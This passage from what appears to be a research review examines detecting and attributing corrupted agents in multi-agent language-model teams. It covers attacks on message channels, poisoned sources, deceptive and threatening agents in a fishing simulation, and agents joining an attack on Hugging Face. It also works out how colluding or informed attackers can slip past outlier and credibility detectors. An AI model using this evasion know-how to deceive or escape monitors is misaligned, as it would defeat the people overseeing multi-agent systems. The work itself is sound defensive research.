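These figures are rough. One point on the diagnostic test is a single question. By the formula above, reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 72% takes about 440 questions in each condition, more than twice as many as the ethics test had, though using the same questions for both versions of the team would reduce that number. The near-reversal of the whole ranking is stronger evidence than any one value, but it comes from one system and one replacement model.

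Nobody had corrupted this team, but an attacker could benefit from the same pattern. If a corrupted Safety and Ethics Reviewer did about as much damage as the replacement model, an owner who tracked only diagnosis would have to detect a change of 1 point, which can take tens of thousands of runs. The owner would also rate the Specialist as useful and have no sign that it made the team's performance on ethics worse.

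In some cases, a contribution score could even protect the attacker. In the same study's programming tasks, a program succeeded if it passed a set of hidden tests. Only the Coder could write programs, so in the teams without an orchestrator, removing it did far more harm than removing any other agent. A corrupted Coder that wrote working programs with a security hole would look just as valuable, unless one of the tests checked for the hole.

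The obvious remedy is to score the team on more goals. This can take fairly little work when the results are already on record, because another grader can mark old programs for security without rerunning the team. Keeping the scores separate is better than averaging them. In the medical team, an average would offset the Specialist's gain in ethics against its loss in diagnosis and hide part of both. But however many scores the owner adds, they won't cover a kind of harm that the owner hasn't thought of, and an attacker can look for one.

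### When the named sender is honest

Sometimes the harm is large and easy to trace, but tracing it leads to an honest agent. This can happen when an attacker alters messages between agents or plants false material in a source that an agent reads.

Suppose all five agents in the flat team are honest and start with B, the right answer. An attacker who controls the communication channel rewrites agent 1's suggestions to the other four as arguments for C. Those four switch to C, and only agent 1 stays with B.

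A leave-one-out test would flag agent 1. Without agent 1, the attacker has no suggestions to rewrite, so the team answers B, and agent 1 gets a value of −1. Backward Propagation Detection would flag no one if the log holds the messages as they arrived, because applying its published formulas to the example gives all five agents a total of −1/3 and a deviation of 0. Neither method checks the channel for corruption.

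A log that also holds the messages as agent 1 sent them would expose the attack, because the sent and received versions would differ. Digital signatures can expose it while the team is still working. The software that runs agent 1 attaches to each message a code computed from the text and a secret key, and the receiver's software rejects any message whose text doesn't match its code. Signatures protect messages only in transit. If the attacker can alter the text before the software signs it, or has the key, the signature will still be valid.

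Signatures can't help with a poisoned source either, because the agent did write the false statement. Suppose agent 1 is the team's researcher, and someone has planted a false figure in a document it uses. Agent 1 quotes the document accurately, and the team gets the answer wrong. Removing agent 1 prevents the error, so a credibility system would lower its score every time this happened. After enough poisoned documents, the team would distrust an honest researcher. A replacement would read the same documents and lose credibility in the same way.

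If two agents read the document and repeat the figure, leave-one-out may give both a value of 0, as it does with other redundant agents. The document is the one thing whose removal would correct the answer, but it isn't tested because it isn't an agent.

Comparing removal with replacement can show where to look. The table assumes that agent 1 is the only route for the harm and that the attack happens in every rerun.

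| What the attacker has corrupted | Remove agent 1 | Replace agent 1 with a clean copy | Keep agent 1 but bypass the channel or document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's model, prompt or memory | Harm stops | Harm stops | Harm continues |
| The channel from agent 1 to the others | Harm stops | Harm continues | Harm stops |
| A document that agent 1 reads | Harm stops | Harm continues | Harm stops |

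If the supposedly clean copy of agent 1 keeps a malicious prompt or memory, the owner will wrongly attribute the corruption to the channel or the document. An attacker who controls the channel could also stop interfering during the test. The copy would then seem to fix the problem, and the owner would wrongly conclude that agent 1 was corrupted.

Removal gives the same result in all three rows, so it can't distinguish a corrupted agent from an honest one in a bad position. To find the source of the harm, an owner also has to record which documents and files each agent used, and test those. In the AI Village case, deleting the empty file would have done more good than removing any of the agents that believed in it.

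### One selfish agent and a shared resource

In some systems, no single answer is wrong, and the damage comes from agents taking too much of something they share. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, studied this in GovSim, a simulation in which agents negotiate over a common resource. In the main version, four agents fish the same waters for up to 12 rounds. Each round, they discuss how much to catch, then each chooses an amount. If they catch too much, the fish run out and the simulation ends.

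One of the four agents was uncooperative, in one of six ways taken from game theory:

- Greedy exploitation: it takes more than its share.
- Strategic deception: it makes cooperative promises that it doesn't mean to keep.
- Threat: it warns that it will ruin the resource if the others oppose it.
- Punishment: it cooperates until another agent takes too much, then retaliates, even at a cost to itself.
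- First-mover advantage: it takes a large amount early, so the others have to accept what is left.
- Panic buying: it takes too much because it fears that the others are about to.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for each behaviour, covering all 12 rounds. It discarded plans that broke the rules, chose the best of the rest, and revised the chosen plan after every round to fit what the other agents had done.

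The table shows how long the resource lasted with each model. The figures for an uncooperative agent are averages over the six behaviours, and overuse is the share of catches above the sustainable limit.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
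| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

With the two GPT models, the fish lasted all 12 rounds when every agent cooperated, but only about half that time when one agent did not. A removal test would find such an agent after very few runs, because the difference is large and cooperative teams always survived. With the other four models, cooperative teams often exhausted the fish, although the paper's summary describes cooperative teams in general as perfectly stable.

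That makes an uncooperative agent much harder to find. With Mistral Large, the difference was about 2 rounds, and results varied a lot from run to run. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the same standards as before would require about 33 runs in each condition. With Mistral 7B, the resource collapsed after one round with or without the uncooperative agent, so survival time would not help to find it. How subtle the harm is therefore depends on how well the honest agents perform, and an attacker is harder to detect in a weak team.

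The behaviours also differed in how quickly they caused collapse. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, greedy and first-mover agents did so almost at once. Threats and panic buying took longer, and deception took longer still. The resource lasted longest with the punishing agent, which did no harm until another agent broke the rules.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues list the lack of work on countermeasures as a limitation, so these results measure damage, not how well a detector would perform. Some of the behaviours were obvious. One greedy plan opens with the message "Going all in from the start. Maximum extraction mode." The scoring model still gave that plan the top score for how hard it would be to detect. Human annotators recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 runs, but they were checking for a known behaviour, which is much easier than finding an unknown culprit.

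The simulation suggests that a defence would need records of each agent's catch. Every catch is a number, so a rule that flags any agent taking more than the agreed amount would expose greedy agents quickly. It would also expose deceptive agents, whose messages sound cooperative but don't match their catches. A defence that scores only messages, as Backward Propagation Detection does, could rate a deceptive agent among the most agreeable members of the team.

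The punishing agent is a harder case. In one of the generated plans, it takes 8 units or fewer for six rounds and warns the others not to exceed 8. Agent 4 then takes 15, and the punishing agent takes 40 in every remaining round. Agent 4's catch came before the retaliation, and correcting it would have prevented the retaliation, so the rule that blames the earliest decisive error could name agent 4. Removing agent 4 would leave the punishing agent in the team, unblamed and able to retaliate again when another agent takes too much.

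## Corruption shared among several agents

Almost every case so far has had one corrupted agent among honest ones. Several corrupted agents can support each other's claims, so leave-one-out may give them all a score of 0, as it does with other redundant agents. They also make each other look less unusual, which is a problem for rules that look for outliers. A short calculation shows when this problem begins.

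### How many corrupted agents an outlier rule can find

Backward Propagation Detection flags an agent if its score differs from the other agents' scores by an average of at least 1.5. Suppose *k* of a team's *n* agents are corrupted and nobody persuades anybody. If the honest agents outnumber the corrupted ones, each honest agent has a total of +1 and each corrupted agent has −1. A corrupted agent's total differs by 2 from those of the *n* − *k* honest agents and by 0 from those of the other corrupted ones. Averaged over the other *n* − 1 agents, the deviations are

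corrupted agent: 2(*n* − *k*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

honest agent: 2*k* ÷ (*n* − 1)

For a team of five, this gives:

| Corrupted agents | Deviation of each corrupted agent | Deviation of each honest agent | Flagged at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | the corrupted agent |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | both corrupted agents |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | both honest agents |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | the honest agent |

When three agents are corrupted, the team gives the corrupted agents' answer, so they score +1 and the honest agents score −1. Swapping the scores doesn't change the deviations, which depend only on the distances between scores. The method then silences the two honest agents and leaves the corrupted ones to decide the team's answer.

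Two corrupted agents out of five are exactly on the threshold, and they can escape detection by persuading one honest agent, whereas a single attacker had to convert all four honest agents in the last round. Suppose both corrupted agents argue for C throughout, and agent 3 switches from B to C in the last round. C wins by three votes to two. By the paper's formulas, each corrupted agent has a deviation of 1.33, the two agents that still back B have 1.17, and agent 3 has 1.0, so the method flags nobody.

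The rule also fails at a smaller share of corrupted agents in larger teams. By the first formula, a threshold of 1.5 catches the corrupted agents only if there are at most (*n* + 3) ÷ 4 of them. In a team of ten, the rule catches three corrupted agents. If there are four, five or six, it flags nobody, and if there are seven, it flags the honest agents. A threshold of 1.2 would catch four in a team of ten, but answer accuracy already suffered at 1.3 in Wu and colleagues' tests.

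They exclude attacks beyond the Byzantine threshold without specifying which threshold. At least two are possible, and with five agents they allow different numbers of corrupted agents.

### Which Byzantine threshold applies

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper about computer systems with faulty parts. In its example, generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some are traitors who may send different messages to different generals. When a commander gives an order, all loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and they must obey the order if the commander is loyal.

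Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey whatever order he received. If the commander is the traitor, one lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

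Lamport and colleagues show that the problem can be solved only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. This applies when senders can write anything, including false reports of what others wrote. If every message carries an unforgeable signature, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can prove what order he received.

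Most of the teams described here have an easier task because each agent sends its final answer to one program, which counts the votes. An agent therefore can't send different votes to different counters. If the program is trustworthy and every honest agent votes for the right answer, the team is right as long as fewer than half of its agents are corrupted.

| Team size | Most corrupted agents that the 1.5 rule catches | Most that agents can tolerate when agreeing by unsigned messages | Most that a trusted vote count can tolerate |
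|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The one-third limit applies when agents must agree on an answer without a central count. Signatures remove that limit, but they only ensure that the honest agents agree about what was sent, so the agents can still agree on a wrong answer.

Both limits also assume that loyal members stay loyal. A loyal general follows the agreed procedure whatever the traitors write, but an honest language model may be persuaded by a false argument. If *p* honest agents are persuaded, a vote is safe only when *k* + *p* is less than half of the team. Close votes did not much trouble Lamport and colleagues, because a few traitors can tip a decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither plan could be called bad. This reasoning does not apply to exam questions, which have a right answer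 however close the vote is.

Honest mistakes also count towards the limit. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts agents that follow the procedure but get things wrong as Byzantine, and notes that reliable agents cannot tell them from attackers. One attacker and one honest agent that mistakenly gives the same answer therefore reach the limit of two for a five-agent vote.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to language models, because their output varies from run to run and the number of corrupted agents can grow as an infection spreads. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), however, reports that teams of language models often exceed the one-third limit, and kept consensus on grade-school maths with up to six malicious members (85.7%, which implies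 a team of seven). This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out a guarantee against everything traitors might do, because an experiment tries only some kinds of misbehaviour. An agent can also check a sum by working it out, whereas a lieutenant has no way to check an order.

A defence cannot count on most agents being honest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their investigation did not test any attribution defence.

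Agents in one team often run on the same model and read the same documents, so a single successful attack can corrupt several of them at once. This makes a corrupted majority more likely than it would be if each agent were corrupted independently. With independent corruption and a 5% chance per agent, three or more of five agents would be corrupted in only about 0.12% of teams.

### Replacing the majority with an outside judge

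An outside judge can remove the need for an honest majority because it assesses an answer without counting its supporters. Suppose three corrupted agents back C and two honest agents back B. If software tests show that B works and C doesn't, the number of agents that chose C doesn't matter.

The system's accuracy then depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the honest agents always find the right answer, the corrupted ones all back the same wrong answer, and the judge picks the right one 80% of the time. A vote among five agents is always right with up to two corrupted agents and always wrong with three or four, while the judge is right 80% of the time in all of these cases. Using the judge instead of a vote therefore makes the team less accurate with up to two corrupted agents and much more accurate with three or four. The 80% figure may be optimistic, since an attacker can look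 for the wrong answer that the judge is most likely to accept.

A judge can also influence the result through the agents' voting weights. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes an earlier system that weights each agent's vote by reputation instead of counting all votes equally. The result then depends on the corrupted agents' share of the total weight. Two honest agents outvote three corrupted ones if each corrupted agent has less than two-thirds of an honest agent's weight.

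Ebrahimi and colleagues make the more general point that an honest minority needs either more influence or more ability than the corrupted majority. The paper's credibility scores can give the minority more influence, but a bad judge can give that influence to the wrong agents.

Setting the weights from questions with known answers is safer, because the answers can be checked without a model. This works only while the corrupted agents cannot recognise those questions.

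Some defences that use an outside model still need an honest majority. The outside model in Backward Propagation Detection marks whether agents agree with each other, so a corrupted majority that agrees among itself gets good marks. Wu and colleagues tested attackers that switched some of those marks between agreement and disagreement. Accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% in the flat team and from 87% to 85% in the hierarchical one. They attribute the small drop to the method's comparison of each agent's score with the majority's, which also requires an honest majority.

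### Independent and cooperating attackers

Luo and colleagues also used their five-agent teams to test how much more damage the two corrupted agents do when they cooperate. The agents passed messages along a tree of links and discussed each question for three rounds before taking a majority vote. The test used 400 questions each from MMLU (general knowledge), CSQA (common sense) and LogiQA (logic).

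Under the independent attack, each corrupted agent argued for a wrong answer without regard to the other. Under the cooperative attack, each knew which agent was its ally and adapted its argument to what the ally had just written. In both attacks the corrupted agents argued for the same wrong answer, chosen in advance, so the comparison shows the effect of coordinating arguments but not of sharing a goal.

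The table gives the share of questions that undefended teams answered correctly, first with independent attackers and then with cooperating ones.

| Model | General knowledge | Common sense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 73.75% → 72% | 55.75% → 53.5% | 48.75% → 43% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 53.5% → 39.25% | 16.5% → 8% | 18.5% → 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32% → 29.5% | 17.5% → 16.25% | 4.75% → 5% |

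On average, cooperation lowered the success rate from 35.67% to 30.33%. This is a drop of 5.34 percentage points, or about 15% of the original rate, though the paper describes it as a relative drop of 5.34%. Most of the drop comes from GPT-5-Nano, whose rate fell by nearly 12 points on average, compared with about 3 for Qwen-Plus and 1 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With 400 questions, a difference of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate on the logic questions was also already too low to fall much further.

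Even under the independent attack, the team using GPT-5-Nano gave the attackers' chosen answer to 81.5% of the common-sense questions, compared with 90.25% under the cooperative attack. Honest agents outnumbered corrupted ones in every team, so a vote among agents that ignored each other should usually have gone their way on easy questions, but the agents' discussion removed this protection.

Luo and colleagues then tested five defences. The averages below cover all nine combinations of model and question set, and the last two columns show GPT-5-Nano on general knowledge.

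| Defence | What it examines | Average, independent | Average, cooperating | GPT-5-Nano, independent | GPT-5-Nano, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.7% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 39.25% |
| Challenger and Inspector | Content of messages | 47.7% | 43.3% | 58% | 41% |
| ARGUS | Content of messages | 49.3% | 47.7% | 62.25% | 51.5% |
| BlindGuard | Graph of agents and messages | 55.9% | 48.2% | 67.25% | 45% |
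| G-Safeguard | Graph of agents and messages | 56.5% | 59.3% | 73.5% | 70.25% |
| STAR | Content of each sentence | 70.0% | 69.6% | 77.75% | 80% |

Cooperation between attackers hurt BlindGuard the most. With GPT-5-Nano on general knowledge, it fell from 67.25% to 45%, not far above the rate with no defence. G-Safeguard, which also uses the graph, fell only from 73.5% to 70.25% in the same setting. On average, it did slightly better when attackers cooperated than when they didn't. Cooperation may make corrupted agents easier to recognise because their messages respond to each other, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

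Challenger and Inspector, ARGUS and STAR have a model check what the agents wrote. BlindGuard and G-Safeguard look for suspicious patterns in the messages and the links between agents. None of these five defences measures each agent's contribution, so their results are little evidence of how well leave-one-out, Shapley values or backward scoring would work against cooperating attackers.

### Correcting messages one sentence at a time

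STAR is Luo and colleagues' own defence, whose full name is Sentence-Level Trustworthiness Analysis and Rectification. After every round of discussion, it takes these steps:

1. A verifier model reads each agent's message and marks every sentence as correct or incorrect, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It writes a correction for each incorrect sentence.
2. The agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences of its incorrect sentences.
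3. If the score is above 0.3, the system inserts the corrections into the message before the other agents use it.
4. In the final vote, the system leaves out the agents it suspects.

In one example, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at the stadium. The right answer is "concert", but a corrupted agent argues for "building". The verifier accepts the agent's first two sentences, about the building's power supply and the technical demands of a concert. The third sentence concludes that the main need is the building's. The verifier rejects it with a confidence of only 0.4, which is just enough to put the agent above the threshold.

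With such a low threshold, a single sentence can also make an honest agent a suspect. Luo and colleagues report that STAR correctly identified more than 70% of the corrupted agents in every setting, but they don't report how often it wrongly suspected honest ones. Without that rate, 70% is not impressive, because every defence could suspect up to three agents per round, and picking three of the five at random would catch 60% of the corrupted ones on average in a single round.

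Correcting suspects' messages accounts for most of the improvement, as it did with independent attackers. Against cooperating attackers, excluding suspects' votes raised the average success rate from 30% to about 42%, while correcting their messages raised it to about 63%.

The corrections may also give the agents the right answer, because the verifier sees the question and writes correct statements about it. With STAR, the GPT-3.5-Turbo team answered 77% of the general knowledge questions correctly against cooperating attackers, more than the undefended Qwen-Plus team. The paper doesn't name the verifier's model, and if it is much stronger than the agents, some of STAR's gain has little to do with finding attackers. Running STAR on teams with no corrupted agents would help separate the two effects, but the published tables don't include any.

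STAR had the best success rate in 15 of the 18 comparisons. G-Safeguard won the other three, all on logic questions. With independent attackers, it led narrowly, by 76.75% to 75% for Qwen-Plus and by 47.25% to 45.25% for GPT-5-Nano. With cooperating attackers and GPT-5-Nano, it led by 52% to 41%. This is probably because an argument can be invalid even if each sentence in it is true on its own, so checking individual facts finds fewer errors.

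However, the lead may not be stable. In teams of seven with three corrupted agents and four rounds, STAR beat G-Safeguard in all 27 comparisons, including the one it had lost by 11 points. On logic questions, it led by at most 2 points with Qwen-Plus and GPT-5-Nano. Honest agents were in the majority at both team sizes, so these results don't cover teams where corrupted agents outnumber honest ones.

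### Looking for groups instead of individuals

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways corrupted agents might work together. They can praise each other's views to make a wrong answer look widely accepted, combine to discredit one honest agent, or reject everything that agents outside their group propose. The agents see only the public conversation and can influence others only through what they write.

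The defence has three layers:

1. An auditor model labels each message as support, a challenge or plain information. It builds a graph from the labels and looks for close groups whose members support each other and challenge outsiders, or for an agent that suddenly loses support while a few others attack it.
2. The system gives the suspects multiple-choice test questions designed to reveal harmful intentions. It chooses these questions by trying them on simulated agents known to be honest or malicious.
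3. If an agent fails, the system permanently removes all its outgoing links.

Applying the paper's formulas to a simple case shows that the first layer alone cannot distinguish colluding agents from honest agents who agree. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 honestly back B, while agents 4 and 5 are corrupted and back C. Each agent supports every agent it agrees with once and challenges every other agent once. The suspicion score for a false consensus is half a group's average support for its own members plus half its average hostility to outsiders. Both averages are 1 for the corrupted pair and for the honest trio, so both groups score 1.

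The test questions provide evidence from outside the conversation. When the corrupted agents faked a consensus, adding the questions raised detection from 63.4% to 83.2%. But Tao and colleagues acknowledge that more adaptive attackers may imitate normal behaviour.

In tests on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, each team of five had two corrupted agents. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest individual attack succeeded on 31.6% of tasks and the strongest group attack on 46.4%. The gap was 19 points with Qwen3-32B and 7 points with Qwen3-235B. Coordination may not explain the whole gap, because the individual attackers also used different methods, such as inserting false facts. Luo and colleagues compared the same group attack with independent attackers who shared a target, and the independent attackers' success rate was only 2.4 points lower on average.

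GroupGuard had an average detection accuracy of 79.8% across the three models and three kinds of group attack, compared with 78.9% for G-Safeguard and 68.2% for AutoDefense, which has a team of models judge the content of messages. The lead of 0.9 points over G-Safeguard is very small with 100 questions per task, though the paper describes it as significant. GroupGuard's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need to train a classifier on labelled attacks, although its test questions depend on simulated agents with known identities.

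Unusually, the paper also reports precision, the share of accused agents that were actually corrupted. It ranged from 71% to 90%, so up to 29% of the accused agents were honest. Two of every five agents in the main tests were corrupted, and precision would be much lower in a system where corruption is rare.

Limiting which agents can communicate may weaken group attacks, but the evidence is inconsistent. In one set of results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the attacks succeeded on 54 to 57% of tasks in a fully connected team and 44 to 48% in sparser ones. However, the paper's main results for the same model show a success rate of only 43 to 46% in a fully connected team, which would leave almost no difference between fully connected and sparser teams.

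### Measuring the contribution of a pair

A contribution test could also look for groups, by removing two agents at a time. The value of a pair is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i* and *j*)

where *v* is again the team's score. Suppose agents 4 and 5 make the same false argument, and either one is enough to persuade agents 2 and 3. The team scores 0, and it still scores 0 without agent 4 or without agent 5. Without both, it gives the right answer and scores 1, so the pair has a value of −1. Every other pair has a value of 0, because at least one of the attackers remains to persuade whoever is left.

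As with single agents, the sign is reliable only if the score uses the right answer. If *v* instead measures agreement with the full team's choice, the corrupted pair gets +1.

A team of five has ten pairs, a team of ten has 45 and a team of twenty has 190. Testing every group of three in a team of twenty would take another 1,140 reduced teams. More tests also produce more false alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate per pair, nine or ten pairs in a team of twenty honest agents would look suspicious by chance.

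A graph like GroupGuard's could reduce the work by identifying groups to remove. In the example with an honest trio and a corrupted pair, it would identify both groups, and two reruns scored against the right answer would distinguish them. None of these studies tested combining the graph with reruns. The combination would also miss diffuse causation, because if undoing the harm takes changes by any three of five agents, every pair has a value of 0 and the graph may show no close group.

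## Testing whether a defence works

Many of the results so far come from tests that omit an important case. For example, some don't include a team with no attacker, and others don't include an attacker that knows how the defence works. In a fuller test, the tester describes the attacker, runs the same team with and without planted corruption, and compares the defence with simpler ways of getting an answer.

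### Describing the attacker

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on multi-agent security in *SoK*. They say a description of an attacker must include its position, what it can do from there, how long its access lasts, and what the defence is meant to protect. The attacker may control only outside material that the agents read. It may be an ordinary user, control one or more of the agents, or control shared parts of the system such as the coordinator or the logs. A good result against an attacker inside one agent does not show whether the defence works against an attacker who can edit the logs.

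The description should also cover what the attacker knows. It may be unaware of the defence, know how the scoring works, or see its own score and try again. An attacker can always ignore what it knows, so extra knowledge helps the defence only if the attacker uses it badly.

The share of corrupted agents can also be a misleading measure of an attack if agents can start other agents. Suppose two agents out of five are corrupted, and each starts two helpers that follow its instructions. Six of the nine agents now work for the attacker, so a defence rated for 40% corrupted agents has to handle 67%.

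### Planted corruption and clean runs

Testers can only check an accusation if they know the true culprit, so they have to plant the corruption themselves. The test in *DART* added three malicious agents to 19 honest ones. One corrupted 70% of its outputs and another 60%. Fixed rates like these let a tester check each flagged output as well as each accused agent. A test should also include much lower rates, although small effects take far more runs to detect.

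A test should corrupt a randomly chosen agent in each run. A useless defence that always flags agent 5 will then find the corrupted agent in only one run out of five.

Two more conditions help interpret the results. Running the attack on an undefended team shows whether it does any harm, since even a useless defence appears to work against a harmless attack. Having the agents vote without reading each other's answers shows how much of the harm comes from their messages and how much from the attacker's own vote.

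Measuring a defence's false alarm rate takes many clean runs. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports tests of an auditor on two simulated multi-agent systems, with ten attacked and ten clean runs of each. The auditor caught every attack and raised no false alarms. But a defence with a true false alarm rate of 26% would still raise none in ten clean runs about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 clean runs with no false alarms.

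The clean runs also have to resemble the team's real work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines detectors that look for planted instructions in what agents read. One of them, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. But it flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs in one benchmark and 67% in another. Its false alarms would have stopped 69% of the tasks in the first benchmark.

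A tester can also check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two such checks for a method that compares models. A null test compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. A positive control uses a case with a known effect, which the method should detect. For a team of agents, the null test could compare two batches of clean runs, and the positive control could use an attacker so crude that any working defence should catch it.

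### What to vary and what to report

The tester should run a five-agent team with zero, one, two, three and four agents corrupted. The run with three is often the most informative, because corrupted agents are then the majority and an outlier rule starts to accuse the honest ones. The test should use questions that a clean team usually answers correctly, because otherwise the attack can't lower accuracy much.

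Researchers should report detection, false alarms and answer accuracy separately. "Detection" is ambiguous when more than one agent is corrupted. If a defence finds exactly one of two corrupted agents in every run, it has found 50% of the corrupted agents, at least one of them in 100% of runs, and both in 0%. Luo and colleagues report the share of corrupted agents found.

They also count right answers separately from answers that match the attackers' target. This can change which defence looks better. On logic questions with GPT-5-Nano and independent attackers, teams using STAR gave slightly fewer right answers than teams using G-Safeguard, but they gave the attackers' answer less often (42% against 44.25%). Both gaps are too small to mean much on 400 questions.

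*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which detects malicious agents from their models' internal activity, is one of the papers that report a false positive rate. It also measures attack success and task completion separately. However, it counts a task as complete if the team produces any final output, right or wrong, so the completion rate doesn't measure answer accuracy.

The defence should also beat simpler systems. One is a plain majority vote, which did better than credibility scores on grade-school maths. Another is the judge model doing the task alone, which Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test.

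### When the attackers know the scoring

Wu and colleagues ran two tests of Backward Propagation Detection against attackers designed to defeat it. In one, the corrupted agents knew the topology, how the scoring worked and the current scores around them. In the other, a corrupted agent altered the judge's marks.

| Condition | Detection, flat team | Detection, hierarchical team | Answer accuracy, flat team | Answer accuracy, hierarchical team |
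|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attackers | 90.7% | 93.3% | 86% | 87% |
| Attackers who know the system | 81% | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Attackers who alter the marks | not reported | not reported | 84% | 85% |

Detection fell by far the most in chemistry, from 91% to 69% in the flat team and from 93% to 67% in the hierarchical one. With 100 questions per subject, falls of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. Chemistry was also the hardest subject, with a single GPT-4o answering only 71% of the questions correctly. Honest agents probably disagree more on hard questions, which would make an attacker harder to spot, but the paper does not test this explanation.

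Accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 points when detection fell by about 10, mainly because most attacks fail even without a defence. The ordinary attack spoiled about one in eight of the undefended flat team's answers. At that rate, missing ten more attackers per 100 questions would produce about one more wrong answer. Sometimes the defence also isolates an agent that the attacker has misled, which can prevent a wrong answer even though it has accused the wrong agent.

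The small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the defence withstands informed attackers. Wu and colleagues do not report how much damage these attackers do to an undefended team. The attackers may have given up some influence to avoid detection, in which case the team would have kept some of its accuracy even without the defence. Wu and colleagues also report no results for other defences against attackers who know those defences equally well.

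The defended flat team scored 83% against attackers who knew the system, which is no better than the 83.3% scored by a single GPT-4o. The two were within 1.5 points of each other in every subject. The team needs much more work to reach the same accuracy, because it writes 30 messages per question and the judge marks 40 exchanges. Its one advantage is that it can tolerate the corruption of one agent, whereas a single corrupted model has no other agents to outvote it.

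The test with altered marks is harder to interpret because the paper gives no detection rate, so we can't tell whether the defence still found the attackers or their attacks just failed. The paper also omits how many of the marks the attackers changed.

The evidence that the judge marks correctly is limited, even without tampering. GPT-4o's 98% agreement with human annotators comes from 50 exchanges, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to nearly 100%. With 40 marks per question, 98% agreement means about one wrong mark per question, while 89% would mean more than four.

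### Reading a small margin

In the flat team, Backward Propagation Detection found 90.7% of ordinary attackers and G-Safeguard found 88.3%. The tests used 500 questions. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.907 × 0.093 + 0.883 × 0.117) ÷ 500] ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The gap of 2.4 points is about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in five. In the hierarchical team, the gap was 5.6 points, or about 3 standard errors, which is much harder to put down to luck.

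Wu and colleagues ran this test three times and report a standard deviation of 0.6 points for their own method. That figure measures how much the result varies when the same questions are rerun, but not the larger uncertainty about how the method would do on different questions. For one run on 500 questions, the standard error of the 90.7% is about 1.3 points. If the 0.6 is accurate, averaging three runs on the same 500 questions lowers this only to about 1.2, while asking 1,500 different questions once each would lower it to 0.75.

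Counting three runs on 500 questions as 1,500 separate results would make the gap look more certain than it is. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

The calculation for separate samples can also overstate the uncertainty, because both methods were tested on the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the results question by question. A lead of 2.4 points is 12 questions out of 500. If the methods differed on 26 questions and Backward Propagation Detection was right on 19 of them, the lead would be about 2.4 standard errors. If they differed on 80 and it was right on 46, the lead would be about 1.3 standard errors. The paper that reported the lead doesn't give the number of questions on which the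 methods differed, so its published averages aren't enough to determine whether the lead could easily be due to chance.

Comparing many defences makes it more likely that some difference will appear by chance, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out. Five defences make ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the ten tests were independent, at least one pair would appear to differ about 40% of the time, given the usual 5% risk of a false positive per test. It also helps to check which subjects a lead comes from. Nearly half of the flat team's lead came from chemistry, the subject in which detection later fell most.

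### Three common faults

Kexin Chu, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, finds three faults in current evaluations. Most use a fixed attack, whereas a real attacker would study the defended system and adapt. They report how many attacks a defence stops but rarely how often it flags legitimate behaviour, and a defence that stops 95% of attacks would be impractical if it also flagged 40% of legitimate behaviour. They also test agents one at a time, even for threats that involve several agents. Chu doesn't count how many of the survey's 116 papers have each fault, but only one of the ten benchmarks it lists covers coordination between agents.

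The table applies these criticisms, and some of the earlier requirements, to three of the main papers on defences.

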